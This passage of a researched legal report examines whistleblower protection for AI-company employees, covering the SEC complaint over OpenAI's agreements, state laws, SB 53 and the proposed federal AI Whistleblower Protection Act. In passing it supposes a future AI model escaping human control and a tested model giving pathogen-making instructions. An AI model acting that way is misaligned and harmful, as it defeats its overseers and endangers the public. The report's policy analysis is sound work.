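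Kohn also asked the SEC to check for breaches of 18 U.S.C. 1513(e). Under this law, retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The law is not limited to securities or public companies, but the information must concern a crime.

Kohn relied heavily on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, to connect securities law with AI safety. The order described AI's risks as a matter for the whole government, and Kohn told Gensler that it required "nothing less" than aggressive enforcement of the SEC's rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule is still in force, so Kohn's case against the NDAs does not depend on the order. But he lost his main argument that the SEC had a particular duty to act because the company was developing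 AI.

### OpenAI's reply

When the letter became public, OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In August, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had cancelled those terms in May for all current and former employees and had since updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

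The word "all" may have been too strong, because according to AIWI, the release that OpenAI promised former employees in May did not apply where the non-disparagement obligation was mutual, meaning the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. The spokespeople's statements did not address Kohn's allegation about whistleblower awards.

OpenAI had told senators that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), both Democrats, asked Altman in a letter which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The answer is essential for a worker deciding whether to report, because the handbook's permission is of little use if the contract overrides it.

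OpenAI has since become more specific. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, stated that the company does not prohibit reports to the SEC or other agencies that enforce the law. Under the longer version issued in January (OpenAI, 2026), employees may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy also treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Federal law doesn't protect the researcher in Variant C, but if her lab had adopted this policy, she would at least have her employer's promise to rely on.

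She might struggle to enforce it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but had no binding language that would let employees enforce the promise beyond what statutes already require. The policy also lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, so it offers little to someone who wants to warn the public.

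### Trade secrets

OpenAI has consistently distinguished raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. When it announced the January policy, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". The distinction matters a great deal in AI because the best evidence of a danger may be an unpublished test result or a detail of how the company trained a model.

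Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a worker is not liable under federal or state trade secret law if she gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. An employer that fails to do so and later sues the worker under the act cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her.

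Kohn told The Washington Post that OpenAI's agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported legal violations to federal authorities. If his description is accurate, OpenAI was threatening employees over disclosures that the act allows.

The immunity would protect the researcher if she confidentially sent secret test results to the SEC as evidence that her lab defrauded investors (Variant B). It would not protect her if she sent the same results to a health agency only because the model was dangerous (Variant C), since she would not be reporting a suspected violation of law. A policy paper, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, proposes letting AI whistleblowers share potential trade secrets with the relevant oversight bodies. It also proposes forbidding employers to block disclosures to the government about significant risks to public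 welfare, even if nothing illegal has happened.

### Grassley's letter and the SEC's silence

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling protected disclosures. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new versions by 15 August. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that period. The figures on requests could have shown how the alleged consent requirement worked in practice, although they would not have counted employees too worried to ask. Bourgeois's public statement covered the changes to the agreements but gave no figures on requests or investigations.

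No outcome of the complaint is public. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024)). More than two years have passed since Kohn's clients filed their complaint, whereas Monolith settled six months after it stopped using its offending agreements. A penalty therefore looks less likely, though the SEC could still be investigating.

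The SEC was enforcing the rule more actively than ever when the complaint arrived. It brought a record 11 cases over efforts to impede whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, and had brought 32 in all by that November, according to GAO. No comparable public count exists for the period since. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the agencies GAO studied cut their staff by 17% to 25% in 2025, and it advises whistleblowers to present their evidence as clearly as possible to an overstretched enforcement division.

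Public criticism has changed some contracts without any known SEC penalty. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. AIWI reports that in the latest AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means that the company has not publicly disclosed such a protection. Its contracts may or may not restrict safety reports, and an employee would have to check her own, probably with a lawyer's help.

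## Do state laws fill the gap, and would the federal bill Kohn supports?

Kohn has suggested that state law might fill the federal gap. In June 2024, days after the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, he told TechTarget that AI developers with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" should have protection under the public policy exception, a state court doctrine that lets workers sue over dismissals that offend an important public policy. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) summarised the interview and reported that about 45 states, including California, have such an exception. On this view, the exception can protect AI workers who go to the authorities even when nobody has broken a law, so the researcher in Variant C, who warns a federal agency about a lawful danger,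 could already sue in most states.

### The public policy exception

American employers can generally fire people for any reason or none. State courts have made exceptions for dismissals that undermine public policy, such as firing someone for serving on a jury or refusing to lie under oath. Most courts look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. This makes the exception difficult for AI workers to use, because few laws address dangerous AI models.

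One of the closest precedents went against the worker. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at a drug company, objected to human trials of a medicine for children and the elderly because it contained a lot of saccharin, then a suspected carcinogen. The company took her off the project and she resigned. The New Jersey Supreme Court recognised the public policy exception but still ruled against her. She had to show that the company had acted against a "clear mandate of public policy", and a medical disagreement about the drug was not enough, particularly as the Food and Drug Administration had yet to decide whether to allow the trials. An AI researcher could reply that no such regulator reviews her lab's model before release, but she would still have to show a clear mandate.

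*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) gives Kohn more support. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and lost his job after complaining to management that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue if he reasonably suspected that the company had broken the law, without having to prove that it had. However, the court relied on federal aviation safety regulations to establish the public policy at stake. So Kohn is right that a worker may not have to prove a violation, but the worker probably does need a law that expresses the policy she was defending.

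The number of states also hides large differences between them. Texas courts apply the exception only to workers fired for refusing to commit a crime, and New York's highest court rejected the doctrine in 1983. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* says only that "some states" have an exception. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders signed by Kohn's National Whistleblower Center, puts the number at 47. Yet the same letter praises a 2025 California law for breaking new ground by protecting warnings when no law has been broken, which would hardly be new if 45 states already did so. Kohn's remark is best read as an argument that a lawyer could make for a fired AI worker but might well lose.

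### California, New York and Illinois

State statutes are a safer basis for a claim. California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law covers private companies, so it fills one of the gaps in Sarbanes-Oxley. If a researcher at a private California lab tells only her manager that the company lied to investors, she has a state claim even though she has no federal one.

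In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) call this statute the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but note that it covers only violations of law. It would therefore not help the researcher in Variant C.

California addressed that problem in September 2025 with *SB 53*, a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The kinds of incident it lists include expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A developer may not retaliate against a covered worker who reports such a danger to the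 state attorney general, a federal authority or her manager, and may not use a contract to stop her from reporting it. If she sues and wins, she can recover her legal fees.

However, SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects the researcher in Variant C if she runs her lab's biosecurity tests. It does not protect contractors, or an engineer who comes across the same results while trying to make the model faster. The threshold also excludes a danger that would injure people a few at a time.

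New York's Labor Law section 740 is broader. It protects current and former employees, and independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. Workers must usually try to tell their employer before going to a government agency, but not if the danger is imminent and serious. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, contains no separate whistleblower protection, but section 740 applies to AI companies like any other employer. Their staff can also report violations of the RAISE Act under section 740.

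Illinois also protects warnings about lawful dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) quote the state's requirement of a "good faith belief" that the activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The researcher in Variant C could therefore sue in New York or Illinois if she worked there, and in California if the law there covered her job. In many other states she would have to rely on the public policy exception.

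### When is a danger "substantial and specific"?

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees. LawAI notes that Congress has also protected railroad workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith.

A federal appeals court explained the standard in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). The government fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told The Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. She eventually got her job back. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be.

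AI warnings often describe serious harm but give weaker evidence of how likely it is or how soon it would happen. A test in which a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen is specific evidence of a danger. A belief that a future model will escape human control is much harder to fit within the standard, even if the harm would be far greater.

### What the federal bill would change

Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. Kohn called for the act's immediate passage that May.

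The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whether or not its shares trade publicly. It would protect two kinds of report:

- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may endanger national security or the health or safety of the public. The danger must be "substantial and specific".
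- **An AI security vulnerability** is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

A worker needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports fits one of these descriptions. She could report to much the same recipients as under Sarbanes-Oxley: government agencies, Congress, her supervisor and colleagues with authority to act. The bill would give the researcher in Variant C the first federal protection written for her situation. It would also protect her if she had told only her manager (Variant A).

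If her lab retaliates, she can file a complaint with the Labor Department under the airline workers' procedure, then go to federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days, much as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she wins, she gets her job back with double back pay, interest, compensation and legal costs. The lab cannot make her sign these rights away or force her to go to arbitration first.

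The bill gives a worker several years to go to court, but she has to complain to the Labor Department first, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. A worker who had read only about the longer time limits could easily miss the shorter one.

Because the bill offers no awards, the incentive to turn safety concerns into investor complaints would remain.

### What counts as an appropriate response?

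The most serious criticism of the drafting concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and the term has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. A company could cite almost any measure, however superficial, to argue that the worker's report did not qualify for protection.

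The reasonable belief test partly addresses this, because the researcher would only have to show that she had good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, not prove that it was. Even that could be hard. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, then releases the model. Whether an employee could reasonably call that response inappropriate would depend on technical evidence about the safeguards, and the company would control most of it.

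The wording also creates a problem for someone who reports a danger as soon as she finds it. If her manager is hearing about it for the first time, the company has not had a chance to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond. A court might well read the bill more generously, but she would be relying on the court to do so. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems, and the remaining standard would still exclude vague or trivial fears.

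### Who and what the bill leaves out

Some of the people best placed to find dangerous models work for independent evaluation organisations rather than the labs that build them. These organisations test models before release, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer. The bill appears to protect an evaluator if her own organisation fires her for reporting to a regulator that a lab had published only its favourable results. But the lab does not pay her, so it is not her employer under the bill, and she would have no claim if it retaliated by ending her access or pressing her organisation to remove her.

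Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, which makes this coverage more urgent. California's law protects safety specialists inside the company but leaves out most of their colleagues.

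Another gap is that the bill provides double back pay without specifying whether that includes shares a worker would have received had she kept her job. Courts have not settled the question. For a senior researcher, the answer could determine whether the remedy covers most of her loss or only a small part of it. Self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

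The bill also bans waivers, but this does little about NDAs because the bill would not punish a company for putting an intimidating clause in a contract. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Its absence is notable because Kohn supports the bill and built his OpenAI complaint on that rule. Gitau and colleagues also recommend protecting workers whose visas depend on their employer, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation.

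### Can whistleblowers make up for missing regulation?

A whistleblower law does not require anyone to act on a warning. If a researcher tells a health agency that a model can help people make pathogens, but the agency has no power over the company, she may keep her job while the model stays on sale.

Supporters of the bill answer that information is most valuable where rules are weak. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* argues that insiders may be the only people left to expose risks as federal oversight shrinks. Bullock and Arnold add that protection against retaliation burdens companies very little, because it does not delay products or prescribe safety practices. They wrote in 2025, when the US had almost no mandatory testing or auditing of AI models.

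These are good reasons to pass the bill, but it would not replace regulation. A whistleblower's report can alert Congress or lead an agency to use its existing powers, but it cannot create a power to stop a dangerous release.

The December 2025 coalition letter, whose signatories include Lessig, Kokotajlo, Hilton and the National Whistleblower Center, strongly supports the bill but opposes trading it for a federal override of state AI laws. State laws define which risks workers can report as violations, and they give regulators something to enforce. If Congress abolished those laws in exchange for the whistleblower bill, workers would gain a federal right to report, but many of the risks worth reporting would no longer be violations. The override could also remove SB 53's protection for warnings about lawful dangers. The bill would replace some of that protection and cover more workers, but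 it would add the "appropriately respond" test.

The federal bill would not fully cover reports about breaches of state law, because its list of violations currently includes only breaches of federal law. A researcher who reported a breach of California's AI safety rules would need state law to protect her unless she could also show a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws to the list.

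### Jacob Coxon and warnings to the public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, in posts on X, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

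The bill would not have protected the posts, because its list of recipients does not include the press or the public. Coxon had also resigned, so he had no dismissal to challenge. The bill forbids retaliation such as blacklisting against former employees, but only for reports it covers.

He might have struggled even if he had taken the same warning to a congressional committee. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what competitive pressure would lead companies to do. Bullock and Arnold think the bill will probably not protect workers who report fears about highly speculative future harms. Evidence that a particular model had failed a particular test would put a worker in a much stronger position than a prediction about the industry, however well founded.

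Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune. They had more to lose than he did because they still worked there, and the bill would not have protected them for posting their agreement on X.

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a worker reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious. They overstate the novelty of this in calling it unprecedented in the US, since Chambers won after speaking to a newspaper and one of the federal asbestos laws covers school employees who bring a problem to public attention. There is still a strong reason for caution with AI, because details that prove a model is dangerous might also help someone misuse or copy it. The proposal excludes classified information but has no exception for hazardous technical details.

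### The bill's prospects

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026, when only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill. In August, Tech Policy Press was still urging Congress to strengthen and pass it. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

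Whistleblower protection has also appeared in broader AI legislation and then disappeared. According to Roll Call, the draft Great American AI Act would have set federal standards for whistleblower protection and overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the draft's successor, described the whistleblower section as the best part of the draft. The section covered the whole industry, did not let workers waive their rights, and had no expiry date. The draft was close to the bargain the coalition had rejected, although its protections would have outlasted the override.

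Obernolte's *The FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026, dropped the whistleblower section. It would have let the public report AI incidents confidentially, but it did not bar companies from firing employees who used the channel. The omission is odd because Obernolte is also a lead sponsor of the House whistleblower bill. His summary of the act listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws it would displace.

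By early December, Congress had three newer proposals before it: a draft SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that none of them would override stronger state laws, so these bills do not include the trade the coalition feared. Their comparison focuses on testing, licensing and liability and does not discuss whistleblower protection. The SAFE AI Act could still help AI workers indirectly, because it would require models to meet government safety standards. A California researcher who reported a breach of those standards would be reporting a violation of federal law, and section 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job at the lab.
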